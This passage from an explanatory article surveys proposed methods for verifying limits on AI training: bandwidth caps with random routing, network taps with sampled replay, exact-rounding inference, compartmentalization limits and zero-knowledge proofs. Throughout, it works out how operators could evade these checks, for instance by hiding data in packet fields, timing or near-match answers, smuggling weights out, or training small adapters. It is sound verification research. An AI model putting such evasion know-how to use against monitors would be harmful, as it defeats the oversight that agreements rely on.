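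Lucid therefore proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly, perhaps weekly. To sort the pods again after a reshuffle, the cheat would have to send each one 14 to 30 terabytes through the capped link, which takes 30 to 70 hours. With weekly reshuffles, the cheat could spend up to 70 of the week's 168 hours sorting and train for the rest, and with compression the overall slowdown would be only a factor of about 40. The reshuffles would have to be daily to keep the sorting from ever finishing.

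Honest operators also have a reason to group their pods, because most serve several models and must send each request to a pod that holds the right one. A cheating operator could declare the stages of one larger model to be different models, and a verifier who never sees the weights would struggle to detect this.

The router also has to deliver every message in full. If a pod could read the first few bytes and refuse the rest, a cheat would waste almost nothing on a failed attempt, and the sixteenfold penalty would mostly disappear. Lucid identifies a similar danger in its own suggestion to let an overloaded pod stop taking requests for about ten seconds. Pods could use these pauses to steer messages to one another, so the router would have to limit how many can pause at once.

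### Models that fit in one pod

The formula applies only to models too big for one pod. At eight bytes per weight, the example pod has enough memory to train a model of up to 3.8 trillion weights, or fewer once memory is set aside for intermediate results. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 fits easily, so every pod can hold a complete copy. A merged update is then useful to whichever pod receives it, and random routing gives no protection.

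The remaining obstacle is the cap, under which sending an update for DeepSeek-R1 at one byte per weight takes about an hour and a half, and receiving the merged version takes as long again. If the pods exchange updates every 500 steps of ten seconds each, they compute for 1.4 hours and then communicate for three. The run therefore takes about three times as long as it would without the cap, if training still works with such infrequent exchanges. A threefold slowdown is a weak obstacle for a determined state, although Lucid maintains that the router and cap would still deny these runs "any efficient multi-pod scale-out".

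The design also lets an operator improve the permitted model. Training all 6 trillion of its weights takes 48 terabytes of memory, too much for one pod, but fine-tuning it by training a small set of added weights takes little more memory than inference. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, can run inside a pod too, also by training only added weights. The company leaves this to a second phase, in which inspectors would re-run a sample of the recorded work.

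Traffic shaping therefore suits an agreement that bans models much larger than today's but allows new ones of the same size or smaller. It would do little to enforce a halt to all training.

### What developers would have to change

Each pod has to become what Lucid calls a pure inference appliance, which takes in requests, sends out answers and does nothing else. Many AI products now let a model search the web, run code or open files while it works. Under this design, the pod could only output a request to use a tool. Software outside the pod would run the tool and submit the result as a new request, which the router would send to another pod at random.

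The company expects little trouble with plain text generation, classification and search ranking, especially where developers already use standard serving software. Researchers would lose more, because they could no longer debug a program interactively inside the pod, install packages as needed or read directly from a database.

Losing the conversation's cache is probably the largest drawback. With a hundred pods behind a router, the next request has a 1% chance of reaching the pod that holds the cache. Any other pod must process the entire conversation again.

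Fetching the cache from elsewhere would be even slower. *DualPath* (2026) describes a standard Nvidia server whose eight GPUs share a storage link of up to 400 gigabits per second, used partly to load caches. Lucid's 72 GPUs would share 1 gigabit per second. At 30 kilobytes per token, the cache for a 120,000-token conversation would take 29 seconds to arrive, whereas the rack could recompute it in about a quarter of a second.

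Even a quarter of a second of a whole rack's time adds up when an agent needs it at every step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. On average, the agents called the model 8.8 times per user request. Of the 54.9 billion input tokens, 95.7% came from the cache, so the servers had to process only 2.34 billion. Without a cache, they would have had to process about 23 times as many.

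That is an upper limit, because each pod could still keep text that many conversations share, such as standing instructions. Production records from Microsoft suggest a smaller loss. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 million model calls by a research agent. The cache supplied 80% of the agent's input overall. It supplied 89% when consecutive calls went to the same group of servers, but only 29% when the second call went to another group. If every call went to a different group from the one before, the servers would have to process between three and four times as much text as now. Microsoft's office chatbot drew only 27% of its input from the cache, so losing the cache entirely would add less than 40% to the work of reading prompts.

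Lucid acknowledges that random routing is likely to hurt performance and says that the effect needs more research. For pods that handle only text, a tighter cap may be a better choice than random routing. If the operator lets each conversation stay on one pod, the routing penalty disappears and agents keep their caches. If the verifier also cuts the cap to 12.5 megabytes per second, the slowdown for the 60-trillion-weight model is about 920, or 230 with compression, which is not far below the original figures. However, the permitted model would take more than five days to load at that rate, so the pod would need a separate one-way channel for approved weights.

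## Recording traffic and re-running a sample

Bandwidth caps can't show which model a pod is running, so some researchers propose checking the computations directly. The operator would record everything that enters and leaves the machines and declare which program produced each output. Inspectors would then pick some of these declarations at random and have the program run again to see whether it gives the same result, a procedure called replay.

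The AI Futures Project includes replay in Plan A. The most detailed design comes from Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, who argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that totals, such as the share of computing power spent on training, are too coarse to expose secret AI development. An agreement might require every model to pass safety tests before anyone uses it, or ban certain uses of permitted models. Totals are little help in enforcing either rule, but inspectors could check both with a record that identifies every forward pass.

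*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking compliance with most rules requires much the same evidence. Once a verifier knows which models, data and code the operator used, it can run whatever tests the agreement calls for. The paper divides verification into showing that declared uses comply and showing that there are no undeclared uses. Re-running a sample of the recorded work checks the declared uses. Recording traffic helps to expose undeclared uses, because an undeclared job that communicates leaves data that no declaration explains.

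Recording traffic and re-running a sample requires far more technology than a cap does, and most of it doesn't exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues warn that operators could probably get around the technical checks until research advances substantially.

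### Following one request

Cankaya's design puts a boundary around each pod of up to a few hundred accelerators and a network tap on every link that crosses it. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group, a short string of bits that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone with the original data can recompute the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data or, in practice, find other data with the same hash.

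The tap sends the verifier only these hashes. It leaves out timestamps because a tap could hide information in their last digits. Instead, the operator and the verifier each record when a hash arrives. The operator keeps the original traffic and can't alter it later without being caught, because the altered version would no longer match its hash.

The operator also writes a manifest listing what each stretch of traffic contains and which model produced it. The tap supplies none of this information; it handles prompts, file transfers and administrators' commands alike, as a stream of bytes.

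Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must then supply the matching traffic to an audit cluster, a small set of isolated machines inside the operator's own building, so that confidential data never leaves. The check has five steps:

1. The audit cluster hashes the traffic again to confirm that it is what crossed the link.
2. It reassembles the prompt and the answer and compares them with the manifest.
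3. It runs the declared program on the prompt.
4. It compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. It reports that the sample passed, or identifies the hashes that need investigation.

If the operator can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match its hash, the operator has failed outright. A different answer on replay may only mean a technical fault, so it leads to an investigation.

The chips that do the replay can be ordinary, unvetted accelerators. They receive only the prompt and the program, and a much simpler device compares their result with the recorded answer. A compromised chip would therefore have to fake a match without seeing that answer.

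The record is complete only if everything that leaves the pod follows from what went in. Much front-end traffic has nothing to do with inference, and Cankaya lists how far a real facility could meet this condition as an open question. For example, no replay can reproduce a temperature reading, so an agreement would have to limit such data to a very small volume. Ordinary network software also splits the same answer into packets differently from run to run, so the operator must either store the packets as sent or switch to software that always splits them the same way.

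### Matching weights to the allowed-model list

A replayed program might still be a training program, and an inspector may struggle to tell from unfamiliar code. The allowed-model list avoids this problem. It holds hashes of each permitted set of weights and its matching inference code, and anything else is forbidden. Under the sample rules in Cankaya's paper, developers would register every model with at least one independent body during and after training. They would submit only hashes, so registration would not reveal the weights. A model would also need approval before its developer could use it internally.

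Two comparisons test whether a job used a model on the list. First, the audit cluster hashes the weights that the operator supplies for the replay and looks for that hash on the list. A match shows that the replay uses a permitted model, but the operator could have used another one for the original job. The second comparison is therefore between the replayed answer and the recorded one, which would usually differ if the original job had used a different model.

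Two very similar models might occasionally produce the same words. To tell them apart, the operator can also record a hash of the numbers the model computes at its last layer for the last token of a long text. Those numbers depend on almost all the earlier arithmetic, so even a small change to the weights would normally change the hash.

The list needs a separate entry for every version of a model, because changing a single weight changes the hash. This includes every fine-tuned version and any copy that the operator has compressed from 16 bits per weight to 8. That would be manageable for a company that serves a dozen models, but much less so for a cloud provider whose customers upload thousands of their own.

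An inference-only rule needs just a check of the model against the list, which gives a clear yes or no. Deciding whether someone used a permitted model for a banned purpose, such as a covert propaganda campaign, requires judgement. For this, Cankaya would have AI inspectors read the replayed text inside the audit cluster, but lists their resistance to manipulation as an unsolved problem.

### Where the taps go

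Taps are cheap where there is little traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* calculates the cost of tapping the external links of a facility with 200,000 GPUs. Based on DeepSeek's published figures for its own servers, a pod of 256 GPUs would generate about 385,000 tokens per second. Chat services often wrap each token in a message of about 250 bytes, so the pod would send out 96 megabytes (0.77 gigabits) per second, and the whole facility about 600 gigabits per second.

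Cankaya allows for a hundred times that amount, since it is unclear what else crosses these links. Even then, about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each would be enough, for a total of $885,000. This would add about 0.01% to the cost of the data centre used for comparison, xAI's Colossus 1, which was about $9.3 billion. The total leaves out installation, guards and the audit cluster.

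Storing the traffic is a larger task. At 96 megabytes per second, each pod would produce 8.3 terabytes a day, and the whole facility 6.5 petabytes. But almost all of that is the same wrapping repeated for every token, so it should compress very well. The tokens themselves, at two bytes each, come to only about 67 gigabytes per pod per day.

The estimates rise for links deeper inside the building:

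| Link | What it carries | How to tap it | Estimated cost as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the outside world | prompts, answers, commands | a device that receives and resends everything | under 0.01% |
| To storage | model weights, training data | hashing all the traffic | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between racks, over optical fibre | gradients, intermediate results | optical splitters and random sampling | 0.2–1.5% |
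| Inside racks, over copper | results passed between chips | modified switches or signal repeaters | no estimate |

An optical splitter is a piece of fused glass that diverts part of the light in a fibre to a second fibre. It adds no delay but weakens the signal, and engineers still have to find out whether the fastest links can tolerate the loss. Some data centres use a cheaper type of fibre for which no suitable amplifier exists, so they would have to replace the transceivers at each end. There is also too much traffic between racks to store all of it, so Cankaya would record only random samples.

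Copper links can't be split this way. A tap has to read the electrical signal and send it on again, which adds a delay of at least 60 nanoseconds at each hop. That is significant for chips that work in step. Alternatively, the maker of the rack's switches could build in a monitoring port. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year to reach manufacturing. Meanwhile, manufacturers are putting more chips into each copper-linked group, so a growing share of traffic never reaches a fibre.

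An inference-only facility can avoid most of this expense. If the operator has already removed the back-end network, there are no links between racks to tap, and the verifier can concentrate on tapping the front-end and storage links. The taps should surround each pod, because pods could exchange gradients unobserved if the taps were only at the edge of the building. Even pod-level taps are little use if the pods are very large. Google's can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one.

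Financial exchanges already use similar equipment to keep evidence of trades. The German stock exchange has 60 such devices in Frankfurt, made by the networking company Arista. Exchanges deal with traders who may want to hide something, but a state with its own chip industry would be a much more capable opponent.

### A gateway without a jointly trusted processor

Hashing alone leaves ways to smuggle data past a tap. An operator could hide a message in packet header fields that can hold almost any number, or in the length of the gaps between packets. Removing such messages requires another device, and neither side would trust one built by the other.

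*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to get around this. It contains processors from both parties and lets each party watch what the other's processors send out. The only components both have to trust are simple optical parts, such as splitters, which they can inspect under a microscope.

An outgoing packet first reaches a component called an active warden, which sets unused fields to zero and replaces the others with random numbers. The numbers have to be random because an outsider who could predict them might hijack the connection. But whoever chose them could use them to send messages, so the two parties generate them together. Each commits to a number in secret, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one party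 chose at random.

The warden then holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing. A processor trusted by the verifier hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes out over a separate fibre. A splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so the operator can compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The hashes also pass through a device the operator controls, in case the verifier's processor is signalling through their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier check that this device hasn't changed the hashes.

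Nobody has built the gateway. The designers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a single outside link often carries 100 gigabits per second. Researchers at Rice University have shown that a warden can run at that speed, but they assumed that everyone trusted the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The design doesn't include cleaning incoming data, since customers can write whatever they like in a prompt. It works only if the pod has no other way to communicate, such as a hidden radio.

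### Hashing fast enough

In Amodo Design's tests, the network card's own hardware proved too slow for a 400-gigabit link. A server with a 32-core processor kept up when packets held 1,500 bytes or more, but fell behind on smaller ones. The link would carry 595 million packets per second if every packet were as small as Ethernet allows.

Using a whole server for each link would be impractical in a data centre with more than 10,000 links to monitor, so the firm expects some plans to need custom hardware. The test speed was far higher than a front-end link needs, though. Cankaya's pod of 256 GPUs sends out 0.77 gigabits per second, about a five-hundredth of that speed.

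The choice of hash also matters. A simple checksum is fast, but an operator could forge it. Amodo illustrated this by altering a message about a payment of 1,000 to read 9,000, then changing a few filler characters until the checksum matched the original.

The two fastest secure methods in the tests use a secret key, which the operator needs to check the verifier's hashes. But with one of these methods, AES-GMAC, anyone who knows the key can construct two messages with the same hash. The verifier could release each key only after the hashes made with it are safely on record, or the tap could use BLAKE3, which needs no key. In Amodo's tests, BLAKE3 kept up with the full link only when packets held 9,000 bytes, but it would be fast enough for a slow front-end link.

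### How many computations to check

Random sampling keeps the cost of replay low. If the verifier replays a share q of all computations and the operator has falsified m of them, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^m

| False computations | Chance of detection if the verifier checks 1 in 1,000 | If it checks 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
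| 3,000 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | virtually 100% | 95% |

Even the lower rate would expose a large training run disguised as customer requests. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses an average request length of 6,000 tokens, based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Split into requests of that length, training on a trillion tokens would take about 170 million computations. A verifier who checked one in a million would expect to check about 170 of them.

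By the same formula, if 0.1% of computations are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many computations there are in total. Cankaya's figure for a facility with 200,000 GPUs is 17 billion requests a day, so the verifier would replay about one request in six million. If it found nothing, about 17 million requests could still be false. That is about as much work as 200 of the GPUs could do, or one-thousandth of the facility, which is in line with the target of a thousandfold slowdown. If the verifier makes 3,000 checks every day for a month and finds nothing, the limit on the false share falls to about 0.003%.

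These figures assume that a check always recognises a false computation, which is reasonable when the check is a comparison with the allowed-model list. But if AI inspectors looking for banned uses missed half the violations, the verifier would need about twice as many checks.

A more serious limitation is that the sample can include only computations that left a record. A pod could train a model without sending anything out, and a pod with 256 accelerators would reach the threshold of MIRI's ban in about six weeks. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps on the front-end network do not directly prevent such training and mainly stop its results from getting out.

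The operator would have to disguise those results as answers to get them out. Suppose the verifier checks one answer in a million, and each answer contains 600 tokens, or 1.2 kilobytes. An operator that sent out three million false answers would have a 95% chance of being caught and would smuggle out only 3.6 gigabytes, about half a percent of DeepSeek-R1. But if each token came with 250 bytes of wrapping, the same number of answers could carry 450 gigabytes, two-thirds of the model. Adding the wrapping outside the tap, or checking more answers, would be safer.

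Inspectors can also compare the declared work with what the pod could have done in the same time. If the declared requests account for only half its capacity, the operator has to explain the other half. This is difficult because honest servers often have spare capacity. Periodic memory wipes would also help by destroying the results of secret training before the operator could use them.

### Why the same inference gives different numbers

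Replay is simple only if running the same program twice gives the same result, and on AI chips it often doesn't. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

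A GPU splits each long sum among many small processors and combines their partial results. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the batch, which is the group of requests the server processes together. The batch size varies with customer demand, and when it changes, the software may choose a different routine that adds the same numbers in another order.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. One run may pick "large" and the other "big", and the rest of the two answers can then diverge. A hash is even more sensitive, since changing a single bit of the data being hashed produces a completely different hash.

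### Reproducing the rounding exactly

Cankaya's paper on exact replay, listed for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests whether these differences are really random. The experiments ran unmodified versions of two popular inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on rented Nvidia GPUs. The prompts were usually about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya repeated each run with the same GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model between chips. The outputs were identical to the last bit, even on cards from different rental companies.

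The number of other requests in the batch made a difference, but their content never did. Above about 4,000 tokens, the number no longer mattered while the model was processing a prompt, though it still did while the model was generating output.

The one source of true randomness was that some routines for weights stored as compressed integers let several processors add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Of the models tested, only Kimi-K2-Thinking gave different results for this reason in its normal setup. Switching to a different routine solved the problem for another model.

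An exact replay therefore requires a record of the chip type, the exact weights, how the operator split the model between chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the operator has to log just one extra number for each forward pass.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, for a verifier who doesn't want to rely on the same chips. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion weights, the program exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers in one attention block, the part of a layer that relates tokens to one another. It also matched complete forward passes on an A100 for texts of 32 and 250 tokens. It failed on some short texts on the H100, where Nvidia's software switched to a proprietary routine and 38% of the numbers in one step came out differently.

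This is good evidence that exact replay is possible, but the imitation has covered only one small model on Nvidia chips. Most leading models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the weights. Several such models gave repeatable results on real GPUs, but Cankaya has not yet imitated one in software.

The estimated computing load is low. Replaying 3,200 requests a day on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would keep about three server processors busy, or at least 30 including the extra work of imitating the rounding. Cankaya calculates that this would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified 0.1% of requests.

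That figure treats the 3,200 requests as independent samples, but they come from only 50 batches of 64. If an operator falsified entire batches, there would be only 50 independent checks, and the chance of detection would drop to about 5%. Picking single requests from 3,200 different batches would fix this. It should take little extra work, because the other requests in a batch affect the result only through their number, which the operator has already logged.

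### Accepting a near match

Earlier methods allow for small differences. *DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, runs the declared model again and tests statistically whether the recorded output is close enough. The verifier can feed in the whole recorded answer at once, which is much faster than generating it again token by token. Amodo Design is building a pilot with network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

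Karvonen and colleagues agree that a simple test for equality is enough when the model, software and chip are all fixed. They expect statistical tests to remain necessary where companies use different chips and software. This is a strong argument for using statistical tests to check commercial services from outside, but it is weaker for a monitored facility, where the agreement can require the operator to log its exact setup.

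If a check accepts near matches, an operator can hide messages by choosing between answers that would all pass. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, based on earlier work by Rinberg and others, that about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way. A facility with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 megabits (5 megabytes) per second. At that rate, leaking the weights of DeepSeek-R1 would take about a day and a half.

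Taps around each pod would make the leak much less useful. A rack of 72 GPUs could send out only 1.8 kilobytes per second this way, so sending a copy of DeepSeek-R1 would take almost 12 years, and one full set of gradients about 24 years. Even inexact replay would keep hidden traffic far below any of the proposed bandwidth caps, provided the operator can't risk having a false answer sampled.

Accepting near matches also makes it hard to detect extra work on the same machine. Cankaya replayed computations on a different generation of GPU and measured which changes could be distinguished from the differences caused by the hardware. Changing the compressed number format shifted the results 27 times as much as changing the GPU did, and changing the attention routine shifted them about ten times as much. Changing the batch size had no detectable effect beyond the hardware noise. An operator could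 therefore add unrecorded requests to a batch and still pass, whereas exact replay would often reveal that the declared batch size was wrong.

### What deterministic software costs

Some developers remove the variation by using routines that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. This makes replay easier, and some commercial services depend on exact results. *EigenAI* (2026) describes one that settles disputes by re-running the request, and a single differing bit would undermine its checks.

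Estimates of the lost throughput vary widely. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, lost about 20% of its throughput with such routines in 2025. A loss that large would cost far more than the taps. But DeepSeek reported only minimal overhead in 2026 for V4, a large model it offers customers. The gap suggests that careful engineering can eliminate most of the loss, though DeepSeek's result is for its own model and software.

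That engineering takes effort because most existing routines have to be rewritten. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that vLLM and another popular inference program, SGLang, have nevertheless adopted the approach, and proposes a less demanding alternative. The server generates tokens at full speed with ordinary routines, then checks them in groups of a fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back and regenerates it before the customer sees it.

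Fixed-order routines produce output that doesn't depend on the batch size, so inspectors can't use it to tell whether the operator processed more requests than it declared. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could instead require routines whose rounding changes with the batch size. Operators would keep their ordinary software and log one more number per forward pass, the batch size, which inspectors could check using the rounding errors.

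## Checking the work without seeing the model

To replay a request, a machine needs the model's weights, the inference code and the customer's conversation, all of which the operator has good reason to keep secret. In trusted replay, the verifier supplies the machine and can be sure which program runs, but the operator has to worry that the machine will leak these secrets. In untrusted replay, the operator supplies the machine, so the secrets are safe. The verifier can still tap the machine's cables and confirm that some program turned the recorded input into the recorded output, but can't tell whether that program was a permitted model, a forbidden one or a step in a training run.

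### Locking the verifier's machine in

Cankaya would tentatively rely on trusted replay inside the isolated audit cluster and keep cryptographic proofs in reserve until they mature. The operator and the verifier both supply computers for the replay, so each has one it trusts, and the system compares the results. Having its own computer protects the operator from a false accusation and the verifier from a false pass.

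A malicious machine might still send data out through its power consumption or radio noise. In separate work, Cankaya estimates that physical isolation could limit such leaks to kilobits per second for less than 1% of the data centre's cost. At 1 kilobit per second, leaking DeepSeek-R1's weights would take 170 years.

The same channel carries 10.8 megabytes a day, so smaller secrets would get out much sooner. An average request of 6,000 tokens is about 12 kilobytes and would leak in a minute and a half. If the verifier replays 3,000 requests a day, the machine could send out almost a third of them in full. A ten-page description of a new technique would leak in about four minutes. Confinement therefore protects weights very well, customers' data only partly, and ideas hardly at all. Under the default version of Plan A, companies would have to be open about most of their methods anyway, so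 leaked ideas matter more for agreements that allow greater secrecy.

With the allowed-model list, trusted replay can identify the model and rule out training for each computation it samples. Without a list, someone would have to work out from the code, which may be deliberately confusing, whether it trains anything. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can answer such questions correctly for every program. An agreement could avoid this problem by requiring operators to write programs in a restricted form, such as a graph of mathematical operations with a limited depth. It could also accept some false alarms.

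### Compartments too small for training

Untrusted replay would be enough if training differed from inference in some way that a verifier could measure from outside. Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose such a difference. The operator first freezes a commitment, which is a hash of the weights and code that it will use. A workload is compartmentalized if its recorded traffic divides into pairs of inputs and outputs that stay within three limits:

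- Each input is smaller than a bytes.
- Each output is smaller than b bytes.
- A machine that has only the frozen weights and code and that one input can reproduce the output with at most c operations.

Inference fits within small limits because an answer depends only on the model and the conversation, not on what other customers wrote. One of the paper's authors gives the example of a very long conversation of a million tokens, which is about 2 megabytes. If each token uses 100 billion weights, the forward passes take roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, excluding the extra work of relating distant tokens to one another. That is about one five-millionth of the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's proposed ban begins.

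A training run on a trillion tokens is 30 to 100 times smaller than the runs behind current models, but reproducing its final weights would still take about a million times more input than the long conversation, and at least a million times more computation. If the operator cut the run into steps no larger than a conversation, each step would need the weights and optimiser state left by the previous one. These aren't part of the frozen commitment, so they would have to arrive as input. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, they would total 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the 2-megabyte allowance.

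An operator couldn't get around the limits by splitting training into smaller computations. Suppose outputs have a 2-megabyte limit too. An operator could compute one set of gradients for DeepSeek-R1 in 671,000 separate computations, each repeating the whole calculation and sending out a different slice of the result. This would be very wasteful but stay within the limits. The next training step would exceed them, because every computation in it needs the updated weights, and the changes to those weights are far larger than 2 megabytes.

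Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their checks while carrying out a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to evade them. The argument is strong for runs that change all the weights of a large model, but weaker for small changes to a finished model. Two megabytes can hold a million numbers at two bytes each, enough for a small adapter, which is a set of added weights that adjusts the model's behaviour. One computation could take in the adapter, improve it slightly and pass it to the next. The verifier can't read the frozen code and would see only small inputs and outputs. Tighter limits would help, and because an average request needs only 12 kilobytes, an operator could put the few very long conversations in a separate category with closer supervision.

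The commitment also can't be permanent, because operators want to install new models. If they could replace it every day, each new commitment could contain the results of the previous day's training. An agreement would have to limit how often operators can replace the commitment or require approval for each new set of weights.

The verifier can't use compartmentalization to distinguish a forbidden model from a permitted one, because both answer questions in equally small compartments. The verifier could require the hash of the frozen weights to be on the allowed-model list. But in untrusted replay, the verifier would also need to know that the operator's machine used those weights and held no others.

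### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For inference, the statement would be that the operator has a set of weights matching a published commitment, and that running them on a given prompt produces a given answer. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about AI verification, presents such proofs as an alternative to secure enclaves, which require trust in the chip's maker.

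These proofs work because checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. Suppose the operator claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The verifier picks a random list of numbers, r, and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr

For n-by-n matrices, the check takes about 3n² multiplications, whereas computing AB in the ordinary way takes n³. The arithmetic uses only remainders after division by a large prime p, and a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses a prime that makes this limit about one in two billion, and adds further tests to make the overall risk far smaller.

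The operator has to turn each of the model's many different operations into equations of this kind. It must also commit to the intermediate results before it learns the random numbers, since it could otherwise adjust those results to pass. Finally, it masks the data that the verifier sees so that nothing about the weights can leak. Committing to so many results takes a lot of computation. Solberg's system commits to 117 billion numbers, including the model's weights, to prove 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion weights.

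### Proving one request in a billion

The usual objection has been cost. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. In small experiments for a commentary on Plan A, proving one output token took over a million times longer than computing it, although the models were tiny and the software was not built for speed.

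Random sampling makes even that overhead less forbidding. If an operator sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs, and each proof costs a million times as much as the original computation, it can prove

0.001 / 1,000,000 = 10^-9

of its work, or one token in a billion. The facility with 200,000 GPUs in Cankaya's example handles 17 billion requests of 6,000 tokens a day, about 10^14 tokens in all. It could prove about 100,000 of them.

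That calculation leaves out the context. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so a proof that starts from the prompt has to cover those too. With 6,000 tokens per request, the number of proofs per day falls from 100,000 to 17. With contexts of 10,000 tokens, it falls by four orders of magnitude.

An operator could avoid this by hashing the conversation's cache after each token. It would then have to prove only that a single step turned the old cache into the next token and the new cache entries. But a false step could now hide data in those entries, which take up about 30 kilobytes, compared with two bytes for a token. With one step in a billion checked, an operator could falsify about a billion steps before it should expect to be caught. Those steps could hide as much as 30 terabytes in total, compared with 2 gigabytes if the data were hidden only in the tokens.

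The table shows how many proofs the same facility could produce each day using 0.1% of its computing power. The last column shows the time needed for 3,000 checks, enough for a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its work.

| Cost of a proof, compared with inference | What each proof covers | Proofs per day | Time for 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 times | one token, taking the cache as given | 100,000 | 43 minutes |
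| 1,000,000 times | a whole request | 17 | six months |
| 100 times | a whole request | 170,000 | 25 minutes |

### How far costs had fallen by late 2026

The last row of the table is now the realistic one. Specialised systems were already well below a millionfold overhead in 2024, when zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights. The same GPU should finish the forward pass, about 5 × 10^13 operations, in well under a second, so the overhead was in the thousands. Solberg's system is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token, partly because it runs on a newer GPU. It proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, which is about 50 times as long as its own inference software takes and about 90 times as long as ordinary 8-bit software takes.

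FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, proves inference on a version of Meta's Llama 4 that has 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Unlike Solberg's system, it keeps the weights secret. According to *Maverick* (2026), which describes a rival method, FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one new token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. Handling 24 prompts together reduces the proving time to about nine seconds per prompt. According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proving takes 71 to 93 times the computing resources needed to process the prompt with ordinary serving software.

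Start-ups are working on this too. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* covers the August launch of Attestable, which raised $20 million. Attestable describes its benchmarks as alpha results from a single H100, with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

At these speeds, proving 3,000 requests a day would be cheap. At 6,000 tokens each, the requests total 18 million tokens. If the facility served a 32-billion-weight model, Solberg's system could prove them on five GPUs for about $280 a day. FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on an H100, so two H100s would be enough if it could handle requests of that length as efficiently as short ones. But by default, a FlashProve proof confirms only the one token that follows the prompt. An optional setting covers every token of an answer but applies a looser test.

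A verifier who samples a few thousand requests a day has more serious problems than the computation needed to produce proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still calls that computation the main obstacle, which is true for a company that wants to attach a proof to every answer.

### The model in the proof is not quite the model in service

Both systems replace the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because the equations in a proof have to be exact. The converted model behaves slightly differently. On a standard text test, Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different most likely token from the original at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's differed from its original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

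Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider such a gap acceptable for inference, but it isn't acceptable when the proof has to match an answer already on record, because a single different token makes the proof impossible. The operator would have to serve the whole-number model to all its customers so that every recorded answer could be proved.

The loss of quality would probably be tolerable. On two common tests of knowledge and mathematics, Solberg's converted Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals. The loss of speed is a bigger concern. Processing 4,096 tokens, 16 of them newly generated, took 1.86 seconds in Solberg's inference software, compared with about 1.06 seconds in SGLang with 8-bit numbers. That slowdown would affect every request, not only the few that the verifier samples, and would add far more overhead than the proofs. Better software might eliminate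 most of it, as DeepSeek reports happened with fixed-order arithmetic.

Song instead leaves the serving software's arithmetic unchanged and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within normal rounding error. In tests on a model with 4 billion weights, recording the necessary data cut throughput by 1% to 13%. Proving an answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights took about 103 times as long as producing it. Song has not yet produced a full proof for a secret model with 30 billion weights or more.

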